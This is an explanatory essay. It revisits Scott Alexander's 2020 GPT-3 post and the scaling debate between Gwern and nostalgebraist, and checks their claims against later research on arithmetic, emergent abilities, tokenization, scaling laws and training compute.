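# Scott Alexander's 2020 "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post", checked against later AI progress

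## What GPT-3 was and what Alexander wrote about it

Scott Alexander published "The Obligatory GPT-3 Post" on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 10 June 2020. The essay is about GPT-3, a text-generating program that the company OpenAI had described in a research paper thirteen days earlier. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but the same in most other respects. Many of Alexander's readers belonged to the rationalist community, a loose network of bloggers and forum users centered on the site LessWrong. Its members had argued for years about when machines would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most intellectual tasks that a person can do. There is no agreed test for AGI. In June 2020 they disagreed about whether GPT-3, which had improved on GPT-2 mainly by being larger, was evidence that AGI was near.

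### The model

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting it wherever its predictions are wrong. A user can then give it an opening, called the prompt, and let it continue. If the prompt is a question, a likely continuation is an answer. GPT-2 and GPT-3 are both neural networks, which turn input into output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts numbers in those layers called parameters, and researchers usually measure a model's size by how many it has. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

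Before GPT-3, people who wanted a language model to do a particular job well would normally fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on examples of the job and changing its parameters. Few-shot learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text. For example, a prompt might give the capitals of France, Spain and Lithuania and then ask for the capital of Brazil. Prompting with no solved examples is called "zero-shot."

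Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3 in the paper *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*. They built it in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same basic design as GPT-2. The smallest version has 12 layers and the largest 96, according to the technical overview *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*. Using one design at eight sizes let them plot scores against size on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions used to compare models. They reported that larger models did much better at few-shot tasks and sometimes came close to the best fine-tuned systems. They did no fine-tuning for any task, according to the abstract quoted in Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI's GPT-3*.

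GPT-3's design, the transformer, dated from a 2017 paper on machine translation. Several groups had since built larger versions, and the largest before GPT-3 had 17 billion parameters. GPT-3 was about ten times that size, and more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2.

### What Alexander asserted, reported and left open

The description here covers only the post's opening, as far as its first sample of GPT-2's writing. That is the part reproduced in the notes to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Obligatory GPT-3 Post* (2020), a spoken version released two days after the original.

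Alexander made few claims in his own voice. He wrote that GPT-3 had no revolutionary advances over GPT-2 and was "just much bigger," and he gave both parameter counts. He added that the researchers were open about this and wanted to test how such networks behave as they grow. All of this is accurate, but that goal covers only half of the paper. The other half is few-shot learning, which Brown and colleagues put in their title and which people later argued about.

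The opening mostly reports what other people had said. Alexander called the post a summary of interesting questions he had heard elsewhere, "especially comments by gwern and nostalgebraist," two pseudonymous writers. He said he broadly trusted both on AI, and he cited their practical work with GPT-2. Gwern had got the older model to write poetry, compose music and "sort of play some chess." Nostalgebraist had built a bot that posted to the blogging site Tumblr, with text from a GPT-2 trained on his own posts.

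Alexander wrote that the two disagreed "pretty strongly on the implications of GPT-3" and that he did not know enough to settle the disagreement. He warned readers to expect "a kind of incoherent post" and hoped it would draw out better comments than his own. The opening then compares articles written by the two models side by side, to give readers a quick overall impression before the detail. It contains no forecast and no date for AGI.

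Alexander and the two writers he relied on agreed that GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2, but he could not judge whether that made it a dull result or an alarming one.

### The case for disappointment

nostalgebraist (2020) wrote his review in late May, first as two Tumblr posts and then as one piece on LessWrong, under the title "GPT-3: a disappointing paper." He worked with language models professionally and liked them. His complaint was that GPT-2 had taught the field something and GPT-3 had not. When GPT-2 appeared, few people knew how much a transformer gained from sheer size. By 2020 everyone knew, and one more large step in what he called "the new biggening tradition" was, to him, "the furthest thing from a fundamental advance."

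He also thought OpenAI had measured the wrong things. GPT-2's benchmark scores had impressed him only as a stunt, like a good painter painting passably with the wrong hand. He thought the model's broad grasp of language mattered more. The GPT-3 paper made the scores its main point, even though they were not especially good. GPT-3 did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that researchers had assembled because transformers had made the previous set too easy.

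Alexander argued that if a model really learns a task from examples in its prompt, its performance should improve as examples are added, and he expected a paper about few-shot learning to show this at length. On first reading, he found many graphs of performance against model size but only one of performance against the number of examples. In that graph, one example helped and further ones added almost nothing. He later noticed a second graph, near the front of the paper, which showed larger models gaining more from extra examples than smaller ones did. He conceded that this graph was more impressive, but still did not think the researchers cared much about the question.

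Alexander thought one experiment deserved far more space than the paper gave it. The researchers invented a word, defined it in the prompt, and asked for a sentence using it. Told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 produced a sentence about a little sister doing "crazy farduddles" during a game of tag. Developmental linguists give children similar tests, and earlier language programs had done badly at them. OpenAI's team tried six words and reported six successes, but did not use a larger sample or compare models of different sizes. This weakens both the paper and the enthusiasts' case, because six trials on the largest model cannot show whether size produced the ability.

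Nostalgebraist's view rested on his judgment that few-shot prompting was not useful in practice. He told a critic that in his own work, a few days spent preparing training examples for the exact problem beat anything he could get without them. He assumed nobody would use few-shot prompting in earnest. OpenAI soon offered access to GPT-3 for that use, which he said in a later review of his post had "blindsided" him. In the same review, he withdrew his remark that this was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, because it was worth knowing what happens across so large a jump in size, even if the answer is nothing very new. He stood by most of the rest, including his complaint that calling few-shot prompting a form of learning had confused people.

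### The case for alarm

Gwern's side of the dispute is harder to date. His commentary first appeared in *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), under a heading that included "Meta-Learning, Scaling, Implications, And Deep Theory." He later moved it into a separate essay, which he said in *July 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020) he had "considerably expanded." The version now online includes a remark dated October 2020 and an editor's note from 2025. Alexander could have read the newsletter commentary, but any given sentence in today's essay may not have been there when he wrote his post. The central claims were certainly circulating early. In the replies under his own review, nostalgebraist named Gwern as one of the people who found few-shot learning impressive because it was new.

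In the current version of *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern says that GPT-3 surprised him. He had looked at earlier large models and concluded that the benefits of size were shrinking, so that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was well past that size, and its prediction error kept falling at the same rate as in smaller models. He also thought GPT-3 was a poor example of what was possible. It used an architecture from early 2018 and was trained only on web text, and its designers had made what he considered elementary mistakes in prompting it. He reasoned that if such a crude model still improved with size, a better design should do more, and he thought a company or a government could afford far larger models.

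His other main claim concerned learning from the prompt, which he called meta-learning, or learning to learn. GPT-2 could do some common language tasks that it had in effect seen during training. GPT-3, he argued, could work out a new task from instructions or a few examples, although nobody had designed it to do so. He explained this by how much capacity a network needs to store what it learns. A small network does well enough by memorizing fragments and surface patterns. Given enough varied text, memorizing every case takes more capacity than storing the general rule, so training favors the rule. When the text keeps switching between tasks, training also favors a general method for working out which rule applies.

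He then turned to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that simple networks become generally intelligent if people make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. It isn't obvious why predicting text should lead to intelligence. Gwern's answer was based on prediction error, measured in bits per character, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine each next letter. Random guessing has an error of 8 bits. A model that has learned only how common each letter is gets down to about 5, and one that has learned which words exist reaches 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and they sound human for a few lines between 1 and 2. The estimate he used for people was about 0.7.

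Gwern argued that the remaining gap, though it looks small, contains almost everything interesting. Knowing that a character called Janelle should be "she" rather than "he" improves the average by less than 0.02 bits, because the situation is rare. The same is true of knowing that ice cream in a freezer does not melt, or that a man who died ten sentences ago cannot speak. A model can close the gap only by getting such cases right, and to get all of them right it would need something like understanding.

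Gwern acknowledged that this argument shows only that a perfect predictor of human text would have to be intelligent, not that a real network trained on a real quantity of text will get anywhere near perfection. He wrote that the reasoning had always felt "too much like a magic trick," since the necessary text might not exist, the necessary network might be impossibly large, or the design might stall at a mediocre level. GPT-3 persuaded him because a network trained only to predict text had acquired an ability that nobody had built into it. When he imagined being asked what still larger models would learn, he answered that he did not know, and that as far as he knew nobody else did either.

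### What would have changed their minds

Despite the tone of their argument, Gwern and nostalgebraist both thought that the standard benchmarks missed what was interesting about GPT-3, and Gwern told readers to look at samples of its writing. Nostalgebraist saw the weakness of the benchmarks as a reason to doubt that the paper had shown much, while Gwern took it as a sign that the model could do more than the paper had shown.

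Nostalgebraist was the more specific of the two about evidence. The GPT-3 paper reported that the model could do simple sums, and he saw two possible explanations. The model might have learned ordinary arithmetic from all the numbers on the web. In that case the examples in the prompt would teach it nothing, so he found it absurd that the researchers had supplied 50 of them. Or it might have a general ability to pick up any formal system from examples, including ordinary arithmetic. He called the second possibility "wild" because it would amount to a kind of general intelligence unrelated to language.

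He proposed telling them apart by teaching the model fake arithmetics in which the familiar symbols mean something else. If the general ability was real, GPT-3 should do roughly as well on these as on real sums, and far better than chance. Its errors should also depend much more on how complicated the invented system was than on how closely it resembled normal addition. A reader objected that many people would fail such a test too, so a failure would not prove that the model lacked reasoning. The objection is fair, so a pass could have persuaded nostalgebraist more easily than a failure could have refuted Gwern.

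He said that a clear upward trend in few-shot performance, with room for further improvement, would also have shifted his view. On several tasks the smaller models scored erratically or not much better than chance, and the largest did markedly better. A commenter called dxu thought this looked like a threshold, comparable to a phase change in physics, and expected larger models to succeed at other tasks that had shown little progress. After rechecking the graphs, nostalgebraist decided that the jumps were "obviously not distinguishable from noise," and suggested ending the discussion. There were few model sizes to plot, and only one was above 13 billion parameters, so it would take results from bigger models to show which reading was right.

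Gwern's position could be tested. He had expected the gains from size to shrink by the time models reached about 100 billion parameters, and they had not. The scaling hypothesis would have been in doubt if the gains had stopped, or if each further gain had begun to require growth that no one could afford. He complained that critics of the hypothesis offered no comparable test, and challenged them: "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The fake arithmetic comes close to an answer, although nostalgebraist attached no number to it. Gwern's own test was numerical only for prediction error. He gave no rule for converting a fall in error into a particular ability, so the hypothesis could survive many failures on individual tasks as long as error kept falling as predicted.

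### How the community took it

In February 2019, Alexander argued in "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" that GPT-2 was a significant advance toward AGI, because he saw intelligence as fundamentally a matter of prediction. He was not awed by its prose. In a passage that appears in (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence*, he rated the best AI of 2019 as about equal to a human brain running at 5% of capacity. He opened his 2020 post by declining to choose a side, though readers of his earlier posts might have expected him to agree with Gwern.

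Most of the LessWrong readers who replied to nostalgebraist took a side, usually against him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then writing about AI forecasts on the site, posted what was for a time the most upvoted reply. He pointed out that OpenAI had predicted in the GPT-2 paper that the same design would grow more capable with size, and had now confirmed it. He thought the confirmation was valuable even if many people had already half believed the prediction. The commenter dxu pressed the same point harder, asking what nostalgebraist would have predicted about a 175-billion-parameter model beforehand. Nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected existing trends to continue, with fine-tuned models still well ahead on most tasks. The GPT-3 paper's results broadly matched this, but dxu thought the answer was too vague to deserve credit.

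Some readers gave numbers for how much GPT-3 had changed their minds. One had gone from 60% to 90% confident that language models could be scaled up further, and from about 20% to 30% that some form of transformative AI was within five years. This reader said their gut feeling had changed more than the figures, since "deep down" they had always thought there was likely to be a catch. Another, who had tried and failed to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic, raised their estimate of the chance that current techniques would lead to superintelligence from below 30% to above 60%. The same reader expected a model ten to a hundred times larger than GPT-3 to handle calculus and trigonometry from a few examples. Others barely changed their views. One gave a 10% chance that enlarging existing designs would be enough for AGI, and the founder of an AI start-up was sure that it would not be.

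The figures come from a handful of people who chose to comment on a contentious thread, so they are weak evidence about the community as a whole. Those of them who changed their views did so less because of GPT-3's absolute level of skill than because an expected obstacle had not appeared.

Readers also downvoted the review heavily enough that another commenter protested, and nostalgebraist later wrote that the response had made him question whether to go on posting there. Two years after the review, however, Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing," and gave the title of nostalgebraist's review as the consensus view. That may well have been the consensus among machine-learning researchers, whom Gwern had in mind in much of his writing on the subject, but it was a minority opinion among commenters on the review.

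On 10 June, almost everyone in this argument was relying on the paper and its printed samples. In July, MIT Technology Review reported in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* that OpenAI had begun letting selected people into a private trial, and quoted a San Francisco developer who said using the model felt "like seeing the future." Gwern had early access and spent his time mainly on poetry. In *GPT 3*, where he published the results, he concluded, as he already had from the graphs, that the increase in size had worked "surprisingly well" and made the model flexible in a way that GPT-2 was not. Hands-on use did not end the disagreement. In November 2021, in the introduction to his essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist wrote that everyone else still seemed either too impressed by the prospect of larger models or not impressed enough.

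## Did the abilities GPT-3 lacked arrive?

Arithmetic is the easiest of GPT-3's weak abilities to follow over time, because answers are right or wrong, OpenAI tested every size of the model on it, and nostalgebraist proposed an experiment similar to one that other researchers later ran.

### GPT-3's arithmetic

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, written in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 random examples of each. Only exact answers counted. With 50 solved examples in its prompt, the full-size GPT-3 correctly answered all the two-digit additions, about 80% of those with three digits, about 25% with four, and 9 or 10% with five. It got 29% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21% of problems that combined three one-digit numbers, such as 6+(4×8).

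Smaller models were far worse. These are the percentages of correct answers at five of the eight sizes, again with 50 examples in the prompt:

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

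One possible explanation is that the largest model had memorized more sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The wrong answers also suggested that the model was calculating, because it often failed to carry a 1.

That makes a simple lookup table unlikely, but GPT-3 still did better with familiar sums. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, GPT-3 was generally poor at sums with large numbers but could do ones that probably appear often in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321. Across language models, accuracy was closely related to how often the numbers in a problem occurred in text.

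### What the fifty examples were for

Neither result shows which of nostalgebraist's two explanations is correct. A model would sometimes fail to carry whether it had learned ordinary arithmetic from the web or had a general ability to learn any formal system from examples.

Nostalgebraist, who had found the 50 examples absurd, asked what the last one could rule out that the first 49 had not. He jokingly suggested a system identical to addition except that "52" means 37.

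The paper's scores support him on the easiest sums. Without any examples, the full model got 77% of two-digit additions right. One example raised that to 99.6%, so 49 more could add at most 0.4 points. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73% right with one example but only 55.5% with 50.

The extra examples did help on longer sums. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 34% with no examples to 66% with one and 80% with 50, and on four-digit addition from 4% to 14% to about 25%. This counts somewhat against the view that GPT-3 could already add and only needed to be told to. But it is weak evidence for a general ability, since the examples may just have made the model use a method it already had more consistently.

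Word puzzles in the same paper came closer to testing something new. In one, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with 100. Such puzzles are unlikely to be common on the web, so the model seems to have learned the task from its prompt. But when asked to read words spelled backwards, it got under 0.5% right, however many examples it had.

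### Arithmetic with the rules changed

Nostalgebraist proposed changing what the symbols mean and seeing whether the model could still do the sums. Wu, Qiu and colleagues tried a version of this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 to add two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 as well as base 10. In base 9, the digits stop at 8 and 5 + 5 is written 11. To check that a model had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number follows a given one in that base.

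Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks in this way, including arithmetic. On most of them, the models did better than chance under the changed rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the normal ones. They concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only in the familiar case, so both of nostalgebraist's explanations were partly right. Their test was easier than his in one respect, because they told the models the rule, whereas he wanted a model to work it out from examples.

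O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MatheMagic*, did test that. They took simple calculations from a well-known set of school problems and applied one of nine hidden changes, such as making a plus sign mean multiplication or making every result 5 too high. Because the ordinary answer was sometimes still right, a model that calculated as usual would score about 20%.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 19.8% with no examples, 73% with eight and 87% with 512. When the researchers also told it the rule, it scored 96%. With 512 examples, the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini reached only 47%, and Qwen2.5 72B, the largest open model in the study, reached 51%. Both did much better when told the rule, so their main difficulty was working it out from the examples.

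By nostalgebraist's standard for a general ability, GPT-5 does far better than chance and comes fairly close to the accuracy one would expect on ordinary sums. He also expected errors to depend on how complex the new rule is, which is harder to judge for GPT-5 because O'Brien and colleagues broke down the errors only for Qwen2.5 72B. That model's results were mixed. It handled simple changes well, such as adding a constant or flipping the sign, and struggled to convert results to another base. But when it had to swap two digits or reverse the order of the digits, it often gave the ordinary answer even after 512 examples.

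Another comparison in the study suggests that skill at ordinary mathematics can make a model worse at this task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 35% with 64 examples, while a version of the same model with extra training in mathematics reached 20%, no better than it would have scored by ignoring the change. The study has no human scores, so it can't be used to check a reader's claim to nostalgebraist in 2020 that many people would fail such a test.

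Two papers from 2026 used logic instead of arithmetic. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026) redefined familiar operators and circuit components in 30 short problems and found that three leading models kept going back to the usual meanings. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave logical operators invented names such as BLIF and TARN, so there was no usual meaning to go back to. One of them, ZENT, was the standard "exclusive or" renamed, to test whether the name alone made a difference. For the open model Llama 3.1 70B, a gap of 11 percentage points appeared on the deepest problems in the main set, concentrated in the new operators with the more complex structure. This is closer to the pattern nostalgebraist expected from a general reasoner. Thirty problems are few, and Llama 3.1 70B was an old model by 2026, but together the papers suggest that overriding a habit is a separate difficulty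 from following an unfamiliar rule.

Smaller open models still have trouble with unfamiliar number systems, even when they can write out their working. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them addition and multiplication problems in base 10 and base 7, using numbers of up to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once, but an average of 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems remained unsolved after all 32 attempts. Because these results differ in operation as well as base, the gap can't be attributed to base 7 alone.

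Failures could also increase sharply with one more digit. One 7-billion-parameter model left 6% of three-digit base-7 multiplications unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. A model's first attempt was a poor guide to what it could do. On three-digit base-7 addition, the smallest model got 8% of problems right on its first try, but Liu and colleagues found at least one correct answer among its 32 attempts for 98% of them.

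### Why the improvement looked sudden

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. Each model was tested on 2,000 problems, so chance would move a score by only a point or two and can't explain the jump. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI trained no models between those two sizes. That last step increased the parameter count more than 13-fold, while the steps just before it were two- to threefold.

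There is also a mathematical reason to expect jumps. A modest improvement at each step of a long task can take a model from almost never finishing it to usually finishing it, as the pseudonymous writer janus explained in a comment on nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Suppose a task takes 100 steps, every step has to be right, and errors at different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.003% chance of finishing. At 99% accuracy per step the chance is about 37%, and at 99.9% it is about 90%.

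Nostalgebraist, who hadn't considered this argument before, objected that writing a page of text also takes hundreds of steps, yet the quality of models' writing had improved smoothly. He suggested that one odd word rarely ruins a page, and that even small models almost always choose an acceptable next word. The calculation produces a jump only when a single mistake ruins the result and accuracy per step is passing through the critical range. He thought arithmetic might be such a case. If a network can add only by doing several operations in order, one in each successive layer, a mistake in any of them spoils the answer.

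Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used similar reasoning in their 2023 paper *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to argue that many apparent jumps come from how researchers choose to score a test. If only a perfect answer counts, a steady fall in the error on each digit can look like a sudden new ability. When they instead scored GPT-3-type models' arithmetic by how many changes each answer needed to be correct, improvement with size looked much smoother.

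The natural reply is that someone who asks for a sum wants the correct total, so an answer with one wrong digit is no use. Janus had made much the same point in 2021, writing that in many tasks, missing a certain standard is little different from failing completely. The two positions are compatible, because a smoother score may help researchers foresee an ability that still arrives suddenly for users.

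### Numbers in irregular pieces

GPT-3 had another handicap that had little to do with reasoning. Before a language model reads text, a separate program cuts it into chunks called tokens, joining characters that often occur together. The model receives only an arbitrary code for each chunk, not its letters. Alexander's post prompted nostalgebraist to reconsider GPT-3's arithmetic, and in *bpe blues +* he examined how this program handled numbers.

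Every one- or two-digit number was a single chunk. Of the three-digit numbers, 45% were one chunk and 55% were two, with no pattern that he could find. The number 485 became 48 and 5, while 495 became 4 and 95. Larger numbers were split just as erratically: 2500 stayed whole, 3500 became 35 and 00, and 4500 became 4 and 500. To add in columns, a person lines up the units, tens and hundreds. GPT-3 received each chunk whole, not as separate digits, so it had to learn separately which digits each chunk stood for.

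GPT-3's scores began to fall at three digits, where the irregular splitting starts. But longer sums also involve more carrying, so this is only weak evidence that the splitting caused the drop. Nostalgebraist himself was unsure how much the splitting mattered, because the same program treats "hello" and "Hello" as unrelated items, yet GPT-3 handled words well.

*Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) provides better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on arithmetic problems with each number split into its digits. The model learned to add and subtract, though multiplication remained hard. Without the splitting, the same model did very badly on four- and five-digit problems. When the researchers tried the method on GPT-3 through the prompt alone, it scored lower than in OpenAI's original tests. Splitting numbers into digits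 therefore helped a model that was trained on the split numbers, but not one that had already learned from irregular chunks.

### The flat curves

Nostalgebraist had also listed tests on which GPT-3's few-shot scores were below those of fine-tuned models and seemed to have stopped rising with model size. He thought the gap was unlikely to close. The 2020 gaps on three of these tests were as follows.

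- WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than a coin toss, although Brown and colleagues tried several ways of phrasing the question. The fine-tuned record was 76.1%, and people score about 80%.
- MultiRC asks questions about a paragraph, each of which can have several right answers. GPT-3 got every part of a question right 30.5% of the time. The fine-tuned record of 62.3% was already above the human score of about 52%.
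- ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another, with examples that people chose because earlier models got them wrong. On its hardest round GPT-3 scored about 40%, where guessing gives 33%. The fine-tuned record was only 48.3%.

People read the same curves very differently. *Predictions for GPT-N*, a 2020 forum post, extended the trends by eye to larger models. It agreed with nostalgebraist that WiC was leveling off, but thought MultiRC was rising in a straight line and could not say which way ANLI was going. The post predicted that about half of the tested skills would gain little from larger models. It warned that all of this was only an indication, since the trends were based on just eight model sizes.

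Fine-tuning was the first method to reach the human level on SuperGLUE, a set of tests that includes WiC and MultiRC. GPT-3 had averaged 71.8. In January 2021 Microsoft's fine-tuned DeBERTa averaged 89.9, just above the human score of 89.8. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. This result supports nostalgebraist's view that fine-tuning was the better way to get high scores on these tests. It also means that GPT-3's low WiC score was a poor guide to what language models in general could learn.

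Alexander wrongly included PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, among his examples of tests where GPT-3 trailed fine-tuned models. GPT-3 scored 82.8%, already above the fine-tuned record of 79.4%, although Brown and colleagues marked that result as doubtful because some of the test may have been in the training data.

### From sums to proofs

Mathematics beyond arithmetic took longer to improve. As late as 2023, *Language Model Behavior* reported that models of this kind got fewer than 10% of competition problems right, even with fine-tuning. In 2026 AI systems proved a series of open conjectures. In November they proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which had been one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

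In his review of the GPT-3 paper, nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to the parent of a ten-year-old prodigy who boasts that the child can get a perfect score on the math SAT in under ten minutes, but admits that the child "hasn't proven any new theorems." He meant that high marks on easy tests were not much of an achievement. Six years later, AI systems had proven new theorems.

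## Was it size that made the difference?

Alexander wrote that GPT-3 was "just much bigger" than GPT-2. A language model can be bigger in parameters, in the amount of text it learns from, or in training compute, the total arithmetic done in training. In 2020 people often treated the three as interchangeable. Later research distinguished between them, and companies also added kinds of training that GPT-3 didn't have.

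### The 2020 scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect a larger model to be better. Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their prediction error, or loss, on unseen text. With plenty of training text, loss followed a simple formula, in which N is the number of parameters:

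loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for GPT-2 and 1.60 for GPT-3, a fall of 30% for a model 117 times larger. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had little effect on the loss, so spending money on size looked safer than spending it on redesign.

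GPT-3's loss was about 1.73 by the formula Gwern took from the GPT-3 paper. He wrote that this was half of GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have mixed his units. His figure for GPT-2, 3.3, is in bits, while the formula gives nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the loss fell by about a quarter.

The law predicts a model's average error in predicting all kinds of text, not what the model will be able to do. Three-digit sums are a tiny part of that average, so GPT-3's jump in arithmetic neither followed from the law nor contradicted it. The law also can't hold forever, because it has the error falling toward zero and some of what people write is unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data.

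### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. For ten times the compute, they advised a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Other companies followed this approach. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but neither was trained on more text than GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

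Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that this was a mistake. They found that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. It normally shrinks over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, and this distorted the comparison. Many of the 2020 models were also very small.

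One of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used was to fit a new formula, with D for the number of training tokens:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and it is the only term that a larger N shrinks. The third is the penalty for training on too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 4 trillion training tokens, some 13 times as many as GPT-3 got. Their result is usually summarized, as in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), as a rule that a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 per parameter. By that rule, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens.

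Hoffmann and colleagues tested the correction by building Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. They had only these two large runs to compare, but the result was clear enough that developers stopped competing on parameter count alone.

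Companies have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to serve to millions of people. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU with about a ninth as many parameters. At least on exam questions like those in MMLU, then, improving on GPT-3 required neither more parameters nor more compute.

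### How much compute has grown

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10^23, operations. OpenAI's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days is equivalent.

The figures for later models are estimates by outsiders:

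| Model | Year | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 480 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | almost 10^27 | 3,000 |

Epoch AI made the two Claude estimates and calls the one for Opus 4 speculative. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest training run it knows of, and estimates that compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The number for GPT-6 Astra comes from The New York Times, as cited in *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026).

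Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that Epoch's compute estimates can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that nearly all the leading models of the past year have no estimate. The companies know the totals but do not publish them. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 were 30 times too high, the model would still have used about 50 times GPT-3's compute.

Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law for compute, a tenfold increase lowers the loss by 11%, so Grok 4's 1,600-fold increase would lower it by about 31%.

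### How Gwern's projections turned out

In a 2020 essay, Gwern made several projections about where scaling would lead. He reviewed the subject in another essay in May 2022, and in 2025 he added comments to both.

- He expected models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. Measured by compute, which is how he extrapolated the loss of a future GPT-4, this was right, and the largest models have probably gone beyond it. Measured by parameters, 100 times GPT-3 would be 17.5 trillion, and there is no good evidence that anyone has built such a model.
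- He thought it possible and useful to go to trillions of parameters. This is probably right but hard to confirm. A forum discussion, *My picture of the present in AI*, guesses from the memory of the available chips that Anthropic's Mythos has about 10 trillion. Such models use only some of their parameters on each token, perhaps 800 billion in this case, and in 2020 Gwern had dismissed parameter counts for designs of that kind as not comparable with GPT-3's.
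- He put the cost at perhaps $10 million to $100 million and called that affordable. For the price, the evidence is mixed. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which is within his range, but there are no published prices for the largest runs. He was right that companies could pay.
- He considered it unlikely that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. This was wrong. In October 2020 he noted that no model had come near GPT-3 in size, yet by early 2022 at least three others were larger. Beside his old question of whether an arms race would follow, he wrote in 2025: "Roughly, yes."

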